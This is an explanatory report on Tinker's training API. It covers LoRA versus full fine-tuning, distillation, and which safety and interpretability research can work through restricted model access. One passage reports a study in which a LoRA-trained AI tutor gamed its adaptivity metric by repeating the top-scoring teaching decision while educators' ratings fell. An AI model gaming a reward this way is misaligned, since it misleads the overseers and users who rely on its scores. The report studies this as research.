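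On-policy distillation can also restore skills that other training has damaged. Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B on a mix of internal company documents and chat data. Its score on questions about the documents rose from 18% to 36%, but its score for following instructions fell from 85% to 79%. Distillation with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher then raised the instruction-following score to 83% and the document score to 41%.

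Researchers can no longer repeat the math experiment on Tinker with the same models, because the company retired both the student and the teacher. It has updated the recipe to use newer Qwen models.

### What can stay on the client's machine?

In reinforcement learning, the *environment* is everything the model interacts with: the questions, the tools it can call and the program that scores it. With Tinker, the environment can run entirely on the researcher's computer. Thinking Machines Lab provides a template in which the researcher defines a new task by writing four Python methods. The researcher needs to send the host only tokens, logprobs and advantages.

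A grader that runs on the client is not subject to the time and network limits that OpenAI puts on uploaded graders, so it can test code on special hardware or use another company's model as a judge. Existing agent software can also often keep running on the machines it already uses. Agent-lightning, for example, runs agents on outside machines, records what they do and turns the records into training data for Tinker. Nous Research connected its collection of environments to Tinker in a similar way.

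Suppose a hospital wants to train a model to answer questions using patient records. The database, its passwords and the correct answers can stay inside the hospital. But any record used in a rollout becomes part of the model's prompt, and the host must receive that prompt as tokens to sample from the model or train it. The hospital can withhold records that no rollout uses, or remove names from the records it sends.

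When the model uses tools, the client's script has to set the advantages of tool-result tokens to zero, because the model didn't write them. The script also has to preserve the exact tokens the model did write. For example, the model might write "unable" as two tokens, "un" and "able". If the script converts the response to text to look for a tool call and then back to tokens, the tokenizer may produce the single token "unable", leaving two recorded logprobs for one token. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) traces unexplained jumps in the loss to this mistake and recommends passing the original tokens through unchanged.

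Keeping the environment on the client also helps a laboratory with secret weights, because outsiders can use any grader they like without running code near the weights. But their rewards can depend only on what the sampler returns. The listed outputs of Thinking Machines Lab's *SamplingClient* include tokens and several kinds of logprobs but no activations.

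## How much is lost by training only an adapter?

Tinker trains only LoRA adapters, so researchers who use it have to ask whether full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, would have given a different result. In reinforcement learning, and in supervised training on small datasets, an adapter usually scores about as well. It falls behind on very large datasets, and even when the scores match, the two methods can have different side effects. Thinking Machines Lab published the most thorough study in LoRA's favor in September 2025, shortly before it launched Tinker. Because the company has an interest in the answer, independent tests matter a lot.

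### The mathematics of an adapter

The full formula for an adapted layer has a scaling factor that the earlier sections left out:

W′ = W + (α / r) × BA

For a layer with d_in inputs and d_out outputs, W is a d_out × d_in matrix, B is d_out × r and A is r × d_in, where r is the rank. The constant α is commonly set to 32. With that value and a rank of 32, the factor α/r is 1 and the formula reduces to W + BA.

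The adapter has r × (d_in + d_out) numbers to train. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs at rank 32, that is 32 × 8,192 = 262,144, the figure given earlier.

The product BA has as many entries as W, so the adapter can change every weight in the layer, but it can't change them independently. The matrix A reduces the 4,096 inputs to 32 numbers, and B computes the changes to all 4,096 outputs from those 32 numbers alone.

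| Rank | Numbers trained in this layer | Share of W | Numbers trained in all of Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,192 | 0.05% | about 3 million |
| 32 | 262,144 | 1.6% | about 88 million |
| 128 | 1,048,576 | 6.3% | about 350 million |
| 256 | 2,097,152 | 12.5% | about 700 million |

At the start of training, A usually holds small random numbers and B holds only zeros. BA is therefore zero, and the adapted model behaves exactly like the base model until the first optimizer step.

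These starting values also slow down the first steps. In the one-weight model, B and A are single numbers, b and a, and the adapted weight is −0.5 + b × a. Suppose a starts at 0.5 and b at 0. The gradient for b is the original gradient times a, or −1.46 × 0.5 = −0.73. The gradient for a is the original gradient times b, which is zero. With a learning rate of 0.1, b moves to 0.073 and a stays at 0.5, so the adapted weight rises to −0.463. Training the weight directly took it to −0.354. The adapter would need a learning rate four times as high to move the weight as far in the first step.

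Dividing by r keeps the best learning rate roughly the same at every rank. BA is a sum of r pieces, each the product of one column of B and one row of A. On the first step, all the pieces are expected to change by the same amount. Doubling the rank doubles the number of pieces and halves the weight of each, so the total change stays the same.

### When does LoRA match full fine-tuning?

Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab (2025) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning in *LoRA Without Regret*, using Llama 3 and Qwen3 models and LoRA ranks from 1 to 512. For supervised training, they used Tulu3, an instruction-following dataset, and part of OpenThoughts3, a reasoning dataset. They tried a range of learning rates for every rank and for full fine-tuning, and compared the best results. They measured loss instead of grading the models' answers, because loss is less noisy.

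High-rank adapters and full fine-tuning had nearly the same learning curves. Lower-rank adapters followed the same curve for a while and then fell behind, and the lower the rank, the sooner this happened. They kept improving, but more slowly. On a 1-billion-parameter model, high-rank LoRA did better than full fine-tuning on one dataset and worse on the other, so small differences in either direction may be due to chance.

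Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker Documentation* turned this into what it called a very rough rule that the adapter should have at least as many parameters as the dataset has response tokens. For Llama-3.1-8B at rank 32, the limit would be about 88 million tokens. The insecure-code experiment had 6,000 responses, which even at 1,000 tokens each would total 6 million tokens, well under the limit.

The adapter also has to cover the right layers. The original LoRA method trained only two kinds of matrices, both in the attention layers. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026) reports that it matched full fine-tuning of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on two benchmarks with 37.7 million trained parameters. Many later researchers also adapted only attention, but Schulman's team found that attention-only adapters learned more slowly than adapters on the MLP layers,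 even with the same number of parameters. On Llama-3.1-8B, an attention-only adapter with 250 million parameters did worse than an MLP-only adapter with 240 million.

The team's tentative explanation is that the MLP layers hold most of the model's parameters. Early in training, how much learning one token changes the prediction of another depends on how well their gradients line up, and the largest layers contribute most to this alignment. Tinker adapts both attention and MLP layers by default, so its users avoid this problem unless they turn the MLP adapters off.

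The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. A formula fitted to 14 models gave a ratio of 9.8, though a ratio near 15 seemed to work better for runs of under about 100 steps. Schulman's team has no adequate theory to explain the ratio. The one they tried predicts that it equals the model's width divided by 2α and so grows with model size, but it did not grow in the experiments.

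Tinker's early documentation nevertheless gave ratios that fit the failed prediction. The multiplier for the full fine-tuning learning rate was 32 for Llama-3.2-1B, which is 2,048 numbers wide, and 128 for Llama-3.1-70B, which is 8,192 wide. With α = 32, these are exactly 2,048 / 64 and 8,192 / 64. Thinking Machines Lab now recommends a ratio of about ten, so a script that still uses the old multiplier could train a 70-billion-parameter model at more than ten times the best rate.

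On 10,000 examples from OpenThoughts3, LoRA fell further behind full fine-tuning as the batch size grew, and raising the rank didn't help. The likely cause is that a product of two matrices is harder to train than a single matrix. Both methods reached their lowest loss with small batches, so researchers can usually avoid the problem, but a large batch size copied from someone else's full fine-tuning run could put LoRA at a disadvantage.

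### How much can a reward teach?

In the reinforcement-learning experiments, even rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of math problems, then Qwen3-8B-Base on DeepMath, a larger and harder set. With the best learning rate for each, adapters of different ranks and full fine-tuning led to almost identical improvement, including on held-out competition problems. With both methods, the model also learned to reason at greater length, check its work and backtrack.

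Schulman's team had expected this because a reward contains so little information. In supervised training, every token in the response tells the model something, and a typical dataset supplies at most about one bit per token. In reinforcement learning, a response of several thousand tokens may get a single grade, right or wrong, which is at most one bit. One of the math runs had about 10,000 problems with 32 responses each:

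10,000 × 32 × 1 bit = 320,000 bits

A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters. Earlier research found that a network can store about two bits per parameter. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a much larger reasoning model, learned from 5.3 million graded responses. Schulman's team predicts that LoRA could reproduce that result too.

A rank-1 adapter would have ample capacity even with finer rewards. If a forecasting reward could take 100 different values, each forecast would supply at most log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits, and the 65,536 forecasts in Thinking Machines Lab's forecasting recipe would supply at most about 435,000 bits.

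The argument shows that an adapter has enough room to store what the model learns from the rewards, but not that a low-rank adapter can make the best change to the model. The experiments are reassuring for math, but a task that requires the model to learn many unrelated behaviors could turn out differently.

The argument also doesn't cover on-policy distillation, in which a teacher grades every token. In Thinking Machines Lab's own distillation work, LoRA was 13% behind full fine-tuning after supervised training on 400,000 prompts. *SRPO* (2026) cites this gap as a limit of LoRA. Distillation then narrowed it to the 6% mentioned earlier.

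### Learning less and forgetting less

A year before Schulman's study, *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024) was less favorable to LoRA. It compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on programming and math, using both continued pretraining on up to about 20 billion tokens and instruction fine-tuning. LoRA learned less in both subjects but kept more of the model's other abilities.

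The amount of data explains much of the disagreement. By Tinker's rough rule, 20 billion tokens would require an adapter with 20 billion parameters, more than twice as many as Llama-3.1-8B has in total. Schulman's team agrees that LoRA does worse at this scale. The results on instruction data are harder to reconcile, because Schulman's team found no loss on small and medium instruction datasets.

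Biderman and colleagues also found that full fine-tuning on code and math makes high-rank changes to the weights, which an ordinary adapter could not copy. An adapter might still perform as well, because two quite different changes to the weights can produce equally good answers. Equal scores are therefore weak evidence that the models are the same.

In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning: An Illusion of Equivalence* (2024), Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues broke each weight matrix into its *singular vectors*, the separate directions in which it acts, ranked by strength. After full fine-tuning, the strongest directions were still close to those of the base model. After LoRA, some matrices had strong new directions unlike any in the base model, which the researchers named *intruder dimensions*.

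For example, suppose training has to change a matrix by a total of 10, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared strengths. Full fine-tuning could spread the change over 100 directions with a strength of 1 each, since √(100 × 1²) = 10. A rank-1 adapter has to put the whole change into one direction, with a strength of 10. If the strongest direction in the original matrix had a strength of 8, the new direction could outrank it.

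The new directions also affected behavior. When the researchers weakened them after training, the models recovered some of what they had forgotten. Overall, LoRA still caused less forgetting than full fine-tuning, even though it changed the models in a more unusual way.

A more recent paper, *What Broke & Why* (2026), found that full fine-tuning caused much more forgetting than LoRA when Qwen3-14B was trained on math with reinforcement learning. After full fine-tuning, the model's score on AIME problems fell from 0.458 to 0.222 when it reasoned before answering. The LoRA runs stayed at about the base model's level, so they avoided the damage but didn't improve the score. The LoRA runs also kept the frozen weights in a 4-bit format while the full run used 16 bits, so the training method wasn't the only difference. The authors warn that the damage can be invisible if the model answers without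 reasoning and always picks the most likely token.

### What other groups found

Researchers outside Thinking Machines Lab have repeated the favorable result, mostly on small datasets. mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret* trained Qwen3-4B on 6,400 supervised examples and also tested reinforcement learning. LoRA matched full fine-tuning in both settings, and its best learning rate was again about ten times that of full fine-tuning. Hugging Face has published instructions for repeating the experiments with its own training library.

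Baseten (2025) tested how small an adapter for writing clinical notes can be before it lacks capacity. With 30,000 examples, each with a response of about 1,000 tokens (30 million in total), ranks 1 and 4 began to fall behind full fine-tuning, while ranks of 8 and above kept up. For a model like Llama-3.1-8B, Tinker's rule would give a rank of about 11, slightly more than this task needed. Baseten's test is separate from Thinking Machines Lab's, but Baseten also sells adapter training and so has the same commercial interest.

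Two academic experiments from 2026 show how easily a poorly chosen learning rate can make LoRA look bad. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) measured how often a model could solve a two-step problem at least once in 64 attempts.

| Training | Learning rate | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0.00005 | 20.4% |
| LoRA, rank 32, first run | 0.0002 | 17.4% |
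| LoRA, rank 32, second run | 0.0002 | 17.8% |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 0.00005 | 4.8% |

Repeated full fine-tuning runs averaged 18.3%, give or take 3 points, so the two better LoRA runs were within the normal variation. A researcher who had tried LoRA only at the learning rate used for full fine-tuning would have seen 4.8% and might have concluded that adapters can't learn to combine steps.

*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on a model that classifies prompts as safe or unsafe, with 15 runs of each method. At the original learning rates, LoRA scored about 2 points lower and its results varied widely from run to run. After the researchers chose a learning rate for each method using separate data, LoRA scored 84.45% and full fine-tuning 84.07%. The uncertainty was small enough to rule out a difference of more than one point. This is about the cleanest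 comparison available, although classifying prompts is much simpler than writing long answers.

For reinforcement learning, *SRPO* reports that a rank-128 adapter reached 97.8% of full fine-tuning's accuracy on AIME'24. Full fine-tuning scored 73.3%, so the adapter scored about 1.6 points lower, or about half a problem on the 30-problem exam. The method also includes a distillation stage, so this is a somewhat harder test than Schulman's.

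Together, these results support Thinking Machines Lab's main claim about scores. The supervised replications are too small to show where the limit is for a large dataset, so researchers who work near it should run their own comparison.

### Does a better optimizer close the gap?

*LoRA-Muon* (Cesista, Crowson and colleagues, 2026) argues that LoRA is often harder to tune than full training when an optimizer such as AdamW treats A and B as unrelated matrices, and that the best learning rate transfers poorly from one rank to another. Schulman's team had found that the best rate changed by less than a factor of two between ranks 4 and 512. mlsquare's findings fall between these two, with lower rates working best for low ranks in supervised training. It is safest to retune the rate after changing the rank.

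Treating A and B separately makes the same model learn at different speeds depending on how the adapter stores it. In the one-weight model, b = 0.1 and a = 0.5 give a product of 0.05. So do b = 0.2 and a = 0.25, and the model behaves identically. But Adam's first step moves every number by about the learning rate. With a rate of 0.01, the first product changes by about 0.01 × (0.1 + 0.5) = 0.006 and the second by about 0.0045.

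Muon, a newer optimizer, works on a whole matrix at once and makes the update about equally strong in every direction. *Approximate Muon with low-rank adapters* (2026) adapts it to LoRA so that the step depends only on the product BA, which removes the problem in the example. This version did better than the alternatives on Moonlight, a model pretrained with Muon.

Tinker's alternative to AdamW is *Dimuon*, which, judging by its name, belongs to the same family. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *What's new*, Dimuon reached a lower loss than AdamW in fewer steps of supervised training, with about the same time per step. In reinforcement learning, the two were about equally efficient. The company recommends Dimuon for work with a large supervised stage. Dimuon needs a learning rate 10 to 100 times higher than AdamW's, and 0.001 is a reasonable start. Switching to Dimuon without raising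 the learning rate will probably give a bad result.

Dimuon also makes it harder to tell how full fine-tuning would have performed. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (Qu, Huang and Horvath, 2026) found that fine-tuning with Muon can damage what a model learned in pretraining if the model was pretrained with Adam, as most have been. Stronger updates did more damage, and LoRA reduced it by limiting the update. A Muon-style optimizer might therefore work well on an adapter and badly on the full weights of the same model. AdamW is the safer choice for an experiment meant to stand in for full fine-tuning, because most of the comparisons above used it or something close to it.

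### Which results carry over to full fine-tuning?

A positive result about what a model can learn with an adapter usually carries over to full fine-tuning. If a rank-32 adapter learns a skill from a few thousand examples or from a reward, full fine-tuning with a suitable learning rate should be able to learn it too, since it can make any change the adapter can. A failure is weaker evidence about full fine-tuning, because the cause may be the learning rate, the batch size or too low a rank. Some projects also need changes that no adapter can make.

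Researchers should be more careful with side effects, which are often the subject of a safety study. Schulman's supervised experiments measured loss on the same kind of text the models trained on. They didn't test whether a model trained on insecure code would also give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Models tend to forget less with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, so researchers who train only an adapter could underestimate how much full fine-tuning would weaken a model's safety training. They could also misjudge how well a new behavior survives further training.

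Tinker users can do part of the check by repeating a run at several ranks. If the side effect grows or shrinks steadily with rank, they have reason to doubt that the rank-32 result describes full fine-tuning. A side effect that stays the same across ranks doesn't prove that it does, because some differences, such as the sensitivity to large batches, don't depend on rank. A better check is to train a smaller open model with an adapter and with full fine-tuning, tune the learning rate for each, stop both runs at the same loss on held-out examples and compare the side effects. This doesn't require owning GPUs, because Fireworks AI offers full-weight training through calls similar to Tinker's.

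This check matters most for claims about what happened inside the model. In *The learner who does not learn*, Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026) trained a LoRA adapter to raise an AI tutor's score on a measure of how well it adapts to students. The score rose from 0.05 to 0.42 on the cases they corrected, but the average rating from 31 trained educators fell from 4.46 to 3.03. The model had learned to repeat the highest-scoring teaching decision throughout each lesson. Thinking Machines Lab's research grants supported the study.

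That finding probably holds for full fine-tuning, because the measure averages separate decisions and so scores repetition highest, however the model is trained. The researchers also examined the weights, traced the change to the model's output projection, and concluded that the model had memorized its training strings there. This second finding may apply only to the adapter, which can change the weights in only a few directions. Full fine-tuning might have spread the changes across the network, and checking that would require repeating the analysis on a fully fine-tuned model.

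## Which research fits through these interfaces, and which does not?

Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz could look for memorization in their tutor's weights because Tinker let them download the adapter. If the base model had been secret and downloads unavailable, they could still have trained and tested the tutor, but not analyzed its weights.

With training primitives, a researcher can choose the tokens, set how strongly training raises or lowers each one's probability, decide when to take an optimizer step, and read back logprobs and generated text. A study fits if it can be built from those operations, but not if it has to read activations, see gradients, write weights directly or change the model's computation.

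| Project | Does it fit? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Train on insecure code and test for emergent misalignment | Yes | It needs only tokens, loss weights and sampling |
| Repeat constitutional AI from a base model | Yes | The client stores the written principles and builds the training data from the model's own answers |
| Compare two ways of learning from preferences | Yes | The client can combine the logprobs of two responses, or run the judge itself |
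| Reinforcement learning with a new reward | Yes | The grader runs on the client |
| Distillation with one teacher logprob per token | Yes | The teacher scores the student's text in one call |
| Choose training data by how badly the model predicts it | Yes | A forward pass gives the loss of each example |
| Distillation on the teacher's full distribution | At a cost | The host would have to return a logprob for every token in the vocabulary |
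| Test a new optimizer | At a cost | The host offers two optimizers, and the client can only change their settings |
| Add a new kind of attention layer | No | The client can't change the computation |
| Change the tokenizer | No | The client can't change the computation or add weights |
| Pretrain from scratch | No | The client can't write the starting weights or train all of them |
| Set a single weight to zero | No | The client can't write weights |
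| Rank training examples by their gradients | No | The client can't see gradients |
| Penalize an internal feature during training | No | The client can't read activations |
| Train a sparse autoencoder | No | The client can't read activations |
| Steer the model while it writes | No | The client can't change the computation |

In November 2025, Thinking Machines Lab published a list of projects it hoped people would try on Tinker. One was on constitutional AI, in which a model learns from AI feedback based on written principles. Most versions start from a model that already follows instructions, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the principles from the existing tendencies of the model applying them. Starting from a base model would make the two easier to separate.

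Another project on the list tests how much a model can learn from a reward by using reinforcement learning to teach it a random number sequence. Twenty random digits contain 20 × log₂ 10 ≈ 66 bits. If each attempt receives only a right-or-wrong grade, which provides at most one bit, the model needs at least 67 attempts on average. In practice it needs far more, because almost every early guess is wrong.

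Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, sorted the work done inside AI companies in a similar way in *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control* (2025). It expects most research on reinforcement learning and on how training affects a model's personality to fit. Work on pretraining and new optimizers needs finer access, but researchers can do it on small models or early checkpoints that nobody needs to guard. That leaves interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, as the main field that needs detailed access to the most capable models. Redwood thinks a majority of research at these companies could do without such access, though this is an informed guess and not a count. (Thinking Machines Lab gave Redwood early access to Tinker.)

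### The projects that fit at a cost

On-policy distillation tries to reduce the *reverse KL divergence* between student and teacher, which at each position is:

KL = sum over all tokens of (student's probability) × (student's logprob − teacher's logprob)

To avoid the full sum, *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) uses only the top 16 tokens. The choice of cutoff matters a lot. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) compared cutoffs in 100-step runs and averaged the models' accuracy over four sets of competition math problems:

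| Tokens used at each position | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo-3-7B-Think |
|---|---|---|
| Full vocabulary | 35.3% | 62.4% |
| Top 16 | 33.0% | 59.9% |
| Top 4 | 25.8% | 3.5% |

Keeping the top 16 tokens lowered each model's score by about 2.5 points. Keeping only four made OLMo perform far worse, and its answers grew from about 20,000 tokens to 32,000. *OPD-V* (2026) used the top 100 with a correction for the rest, and calls this "virtually lossless" because the remaining tokens held less than 10⁻¹³ of the probability. That figure doesn't measure how well the student does after training, but a cutoff of 100 is probably safe for most purposes. At four bytes each, 100 logprobs per position take 400 kilobytes for a 1,000-token response, compared with 600 megabytes for the full vocabulary.

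Tinker now has a way to avoid the cutoff. According to Thinking Machines Lab, the sampling call can randomly draw several alternative tokens from the model's distribution at every position of a text, and it can also return the logprobs of any tokens the client specifies. The client can therefore draw tokens from the student and score them with the teacher. Suppose the student gives "blue" 0.27 and "green" 0.73, and the teacher gives them 0.60 and 0.40. Each "blue" contributes ln(0.27 / 0.60) = −0.80 and each "green" ln(0.73 / 0.40) = 0.60. Over many draws, the average is 0.22, the full KL. Keeping only the student's top token would give 0.73 × 0.60 = 0.44, twice the true value. Random draws include rare tokens in the right proportion, but they make the gradient noisier, and Tinker limits how many a client can request.

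New optimizers are harder, because Tinker's `optim_step` accepts settings but no new update rule. The settings go further than they seem to. On its first step, Adam moves each weight by

learning rate × gradient / (|gradient| + ε)

where ε is normally too small to matter. If the client sets ε to 1,000 and the learning rate to 100, the one-weight model moves by 100 × 1.46 / 1,001.46 ≈ 0.146. Plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 gives the same move, so a researcher could imitate that method if the host accepts such extreme settings. An optimizer that works on whole matrices, like Muon, would need either the gradients or a host willing to build it in, as Thinking Machines Lab did with Dimuon. The cheaper course is Redwood's, to develop the optimizer on a small public model and ask a host to add it only if it works.

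### Changing the network or its weights

To test a new attention layer, a researcher has to change the code that runs the model. The smallest safe addition would be a menu of layers that the host has written, from which the researcher picks one when creating the training client. Researchers could then compare known designs but not try new ones. A frozen base model would also be a poor place to test a new design, since its other layers learned to work with the old attention.

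A new tokenizer needs new weights. Adding 1,000 tokens to the vocabulary of a model with a hidden size of 4,096 takes 4.1 million new weights in the input embedding, and often as many again in the output layer. A call such as `add_tokens(1000)` could create these weights and train them along with the adapter. Replacing the whole vocabulary would be closer to pretraining the model again.

Pretraining from scratch would require the host to offer a call that creates a model with random weights and trains all of them. Such a model contains no secret weights at the start, so a restricted interface protects little beyond the host's architecture and training code, and the researcher mainly needs GPUs.

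A rank-1 adapter can edit a single weight. If B is zero except for a 1 in row 7, and A is zero except for 0.3 in column 12, then BA adds 0.3 to the weight in row 7, column 12 and changes nothing else. The researcher would only need permission to upload an adapter, but the weight-loading calls that Thinking Machines Lab documents for the training client take a path to a checkpoint already on Tinker, not a file from the researcher. Setting the weight to exactly zero would take one more call, because the researcher doesn't know the current value and can't subtract it. The host could zero the weight without revealing that value.

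### Tracing behavior to training examples

If a model starts giving malicious advice, a researcher may want to know which training examples caused it. Many methods compare the gradient of each training example with the gradient of the bad answer. If the two point the same way, training on that example made the answer more likely. Tinker sums the gradients of each batch on the host, so the client can't compare them one by one.

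A full gradient for a rank-32 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B has about 88 million numbers, or 350 megabytes at four bytes each. Some of the methods tested in *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) compress gradients with random projections, which roughly preserve how well two gradients line up. One of them, LESS, reduces each gradient to 8,192 numbers, or 33 kilobytes. Another, LoGra, records gradients with its own training software, which a Tinker client can't install on the host. The smallest useful call would return one number, the dot product of two examples' gradients.

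A patient researcher can approximate that product without a new call. They take a small step on one training example and measure how the loss on the bad answer changes:

change in loss ≈ −(learning rate) × (product of the two gradients)

In the one-weight model, the gradient is −1.46 for "blue" and 0.54 for "green". Because the signs are opposite, a small plain gradient step on either example raises the loss on the other. With a learning rate of 0.01, a step on "blue" raises the loss on "green" by 0.01 × 1.46 × 0.54 ≈ 0.008. With 10,000 training examples, the client would have to restore the same checkpoint 10,000 times, so the method is practical for checking a few dozen suspected examples but not for searching a whole dataset.

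### Reading and changing activations

Interpretability researchers mostly work with the *residual stream*, the list of numbers that each layer receives, adds to and passes on. A *probe* is a small classifier trained on these numbers, for instance to detect when a model is lying. A sparse autoencoder needs far more data than a probe. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control* calculated that, for a model whose residual stream is 10,000 numbers wide, one million activations at two bytes per number take up 20 gigabytes. The commenter added that researchers commonly train sparse autoencoders on more than 500 million activations, which would take up more than 10 terabytes.

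It would therefore make sense to do the calculation where the model runs, even if the weights were public. The host could train a probe on texts the client has labeled and return one score per text. Bucknall and Trager (2023) also point out in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* that a researcher can train a probe without seeing the activations it learns from. For a sparse autoencoder, the host could run the training and return only the index numbers of the features active at each token.

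Penalizing a feature such as GPT-4o's "toxic persona" would take even less. The client could name a layer and supply a direction, and the host would return how strongly each token's activation points in that direction. For a 1,000-token response, the host would return 1,000 of these numbers in addition to the 1,000 logprobs. The client could then use the new numbers in its loss and send back a derivative for each, as it does for logprobs.

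To support steering, the sampling call would need two more arguments, a vector and the layer to add it to. A vector of 10,000 numbers is only 20 kilobytes. Another comment in the LessWrong discussion estimates that reading and adding to residual streams, even at just one layer, would cover a significant majority of interpretability work on frontier models. The same comment warns that enough activations might let someone copy the weights, so a host with a secret model would need to check what these calls reveal before adding them.

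### Following one intervention through NNsight

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) already provides much of this access for models with public weights. It runs NNsight experiments on large hosted models. NNsight is an open-source Python library for reading and changing a network's internals. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2025) describes both. A client sends NDIF an *intervention graph*, which describes what to do inside the model.

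Suppose a researcher has a vector, `direction`, that they think represents bad weather. They want to know whether adding it halfway through Llama 3.1 405B makes "blue" a less likely answer to "The sky is". The code looks roughly like this:

```python
with model.trace("The sky is", remote=True):
    state = model.model.layers[60].output[0]
    state[:, -1] += direction
    score = model.lm_head.output[0, -1, blue].save()
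```

1. The researcher runs the code on an ordinary computer, which doesn't have the weights. NNsight records the operations instead of carrying them out.
2. The library turns them into a graph with a few steps: take the output of layer 60, add the vector at the last token, let the model continue, and pick out the score for "blue".
3. The client sends the graph, the prompt and the vector to NDIF. The vector has 16,384 numbers, or 33 kilobytes at two bytes each.
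4. NDIF has already loaded the model across several GPUs. It runs the early layers as usual, adds the vector to the output of layer 60, and runs the rest on the changed numbers.
5. NDIF returns the values the researcher marked with `.save()`. Here that is a single number, which the researcher compares with the score from a run without the vector.

The activations of layer 60 stay on the host unless the researcher saves them too. Larger models take longer to load, but NDIF's users skip that wait because they share a copy that is already running. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also compared NDIF with Petals, a system that spreads a model over volunteers' computers. The two were about equally fast for ordinary text generation, but NDIF was much faster for interventions because Petals has to send more data between machines.

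NNsight also gives access to gradients and parameters, so it could support most of the failed projects that depend on a model's internals. A user could save an entire weight matrix, which is harmless with Llama. If the weights were secret, the host would have to inspect each graph and reject any that read parameters. A graph is easier to inspect than a Python program because it can contain only a limited set of operations. A LessWrong commenter who had talked to NNsight's engineers said they saw little risk of malicious code getting through. The commenter still considered NNsight a far larger target for attackers than Tinker, which runs no user code of this kind.

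### Studies that used Tinker

In the tutoring study, Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz used Tinker to test whether a bigger adapter would learn to adapt to students or just memorize more. They trained Qwen3-32B on 589 corrected lessons at ranks 1, 4, 8 and 16. They couldn't change the LoRA constant α, which Tinker keeps at 32, so the scaling factor α/r fell from 32 to 2 as the rank rose. The researchers point out that their comparison therefore changed the adapter's capacity and the scale of its updates at once.

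This didn't affect their main finding, since the model repeated the same teaching choices throughout every lesson at all four ranks, but it could matter in a study with a less extreme result. The factor does keep the size of the first step about the same at every rank, so the problem may be smaller than a sixteenfold change suggests. An extra argument for α would solve it. They also left the random seed unset and trained each version once, which makes small differences between ranks hard to interpret. Thinking Machines Lab lists a seed among the options for a new run, so other researchers can set one.

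In *Pioneer Agent*, Atreja, White and colleagues (2026) used Tinker to study data selection by an AI agent. The agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the training data and settings, trained a small model, studied the model's mistakes and tried again. The base version of Llama-3.2-3B scored 5.3% on a set of multiple-choice science questions. Random guessing among four options would score about 25%, so the model was mostly failing to answer in the required form. Training on the answer format raised its score to 61.3%, and adding step-by-step reasoning raised it to 68.6%. The sixth iteration combined ideas from two lines of experiments and reached 72.6%, and the next five iterations all scored lower than that.

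An agent can run this kind of search through Tinker because each attempt takes only 10 to 30 minutes and does not require access to the model's internals. But the agent used Tinker only for models that generate text. It trained GLiNER2, a small model that labels names and categories, by other means, sometimes updating all its weights. GLiNER2 has its own output layers, which an interface built around next-token logprobs does not support.

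Costa and Vicente also trained through Tinker, but they needed Qwen3-235B's public weights to analyze its activations. If the weights had been private, they could only have measured the model's behavior.

### What access do outside researchers need?

Bucknall and Trager tried to answer this question by examining 66 AI safety papers and interviewing 12 researchers. They divided access into sampling, fine-tuning, inspecting internals, modifying internals, and background information about the model.

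| Where the authors worked | Papers | Own organization's model | API | Open model | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | 37 | 26 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| Universities | 18 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 2 |
| Both | 10 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Independent | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

None of the 19 alignment papers or 25 interpretability papers relied on an API alone. Almost three quarters of the alignment papers fine-tuned a model. Papers that evaluated models' abilities mostly needed only samples, and a third of them used just an API. These counts probably overstate how often safety researchers can use a company's own models, because the search began with the publications of five AI companies and research organizations, then added papers that cited them.

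In the interviews, seven researchers, all academics, said that whether they could do a project often depended on access. Eight complained that APIs provided too little information about the models behind them. One researcher attributed a model's odd behavior to reinforcement learning from human feedback, then learned after publishing that the model had never had such training.

Bucknall and Trager recommend that companies build a "research API" with logprobs, fine-tuning, families of related models, better information about each model, and versions that stay available. Tinker offers the first three, and the developers of its models usually publish the technical details. It does less well at keeping old versions available, since Thinking Machines Lab has retired models that its own published experiments used. Bucknall and Trager also suggest giving deeper access only to researchers who have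 earned more trust.

Casper and colleagues (2024) want auditors to have more access. They argue that auditors who can only send prompts may miss serious flaws, while access to weights, activations and gradients lets auditors attack a model more effectively, interpret it more thoroughly and fine-tune it. They also want auditors to see documents about how the developer trained and tested the model. A Tinker-style interface to a closed model would allow fine-tuning but not gradient-based attacks or interpretability work, and it could not replace the documents.

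Access to closed models since then has improved in some ways and worsened in others. Uploading files to OpenAI's fine-tuning service was enough for researchers to discover emergent misalignment in 2025, but OpenAI began closing the service in 2026. That same year, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues argued for giving outside testers wider access when they test models for dangerous capabilities.

### Would open models do instead?

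One could argue that researchers don't need closed models, because anyone can download a strong open one and do whatever they like with it. This argument is stronger now than in 2023, when Bucknall and Trager's interviewees described the best open models as barely adequate for some projects. Goodfire, an interpretability company, has since collected 3 billion activations in one night from Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion parameters, and steered the model while it was reasoning.

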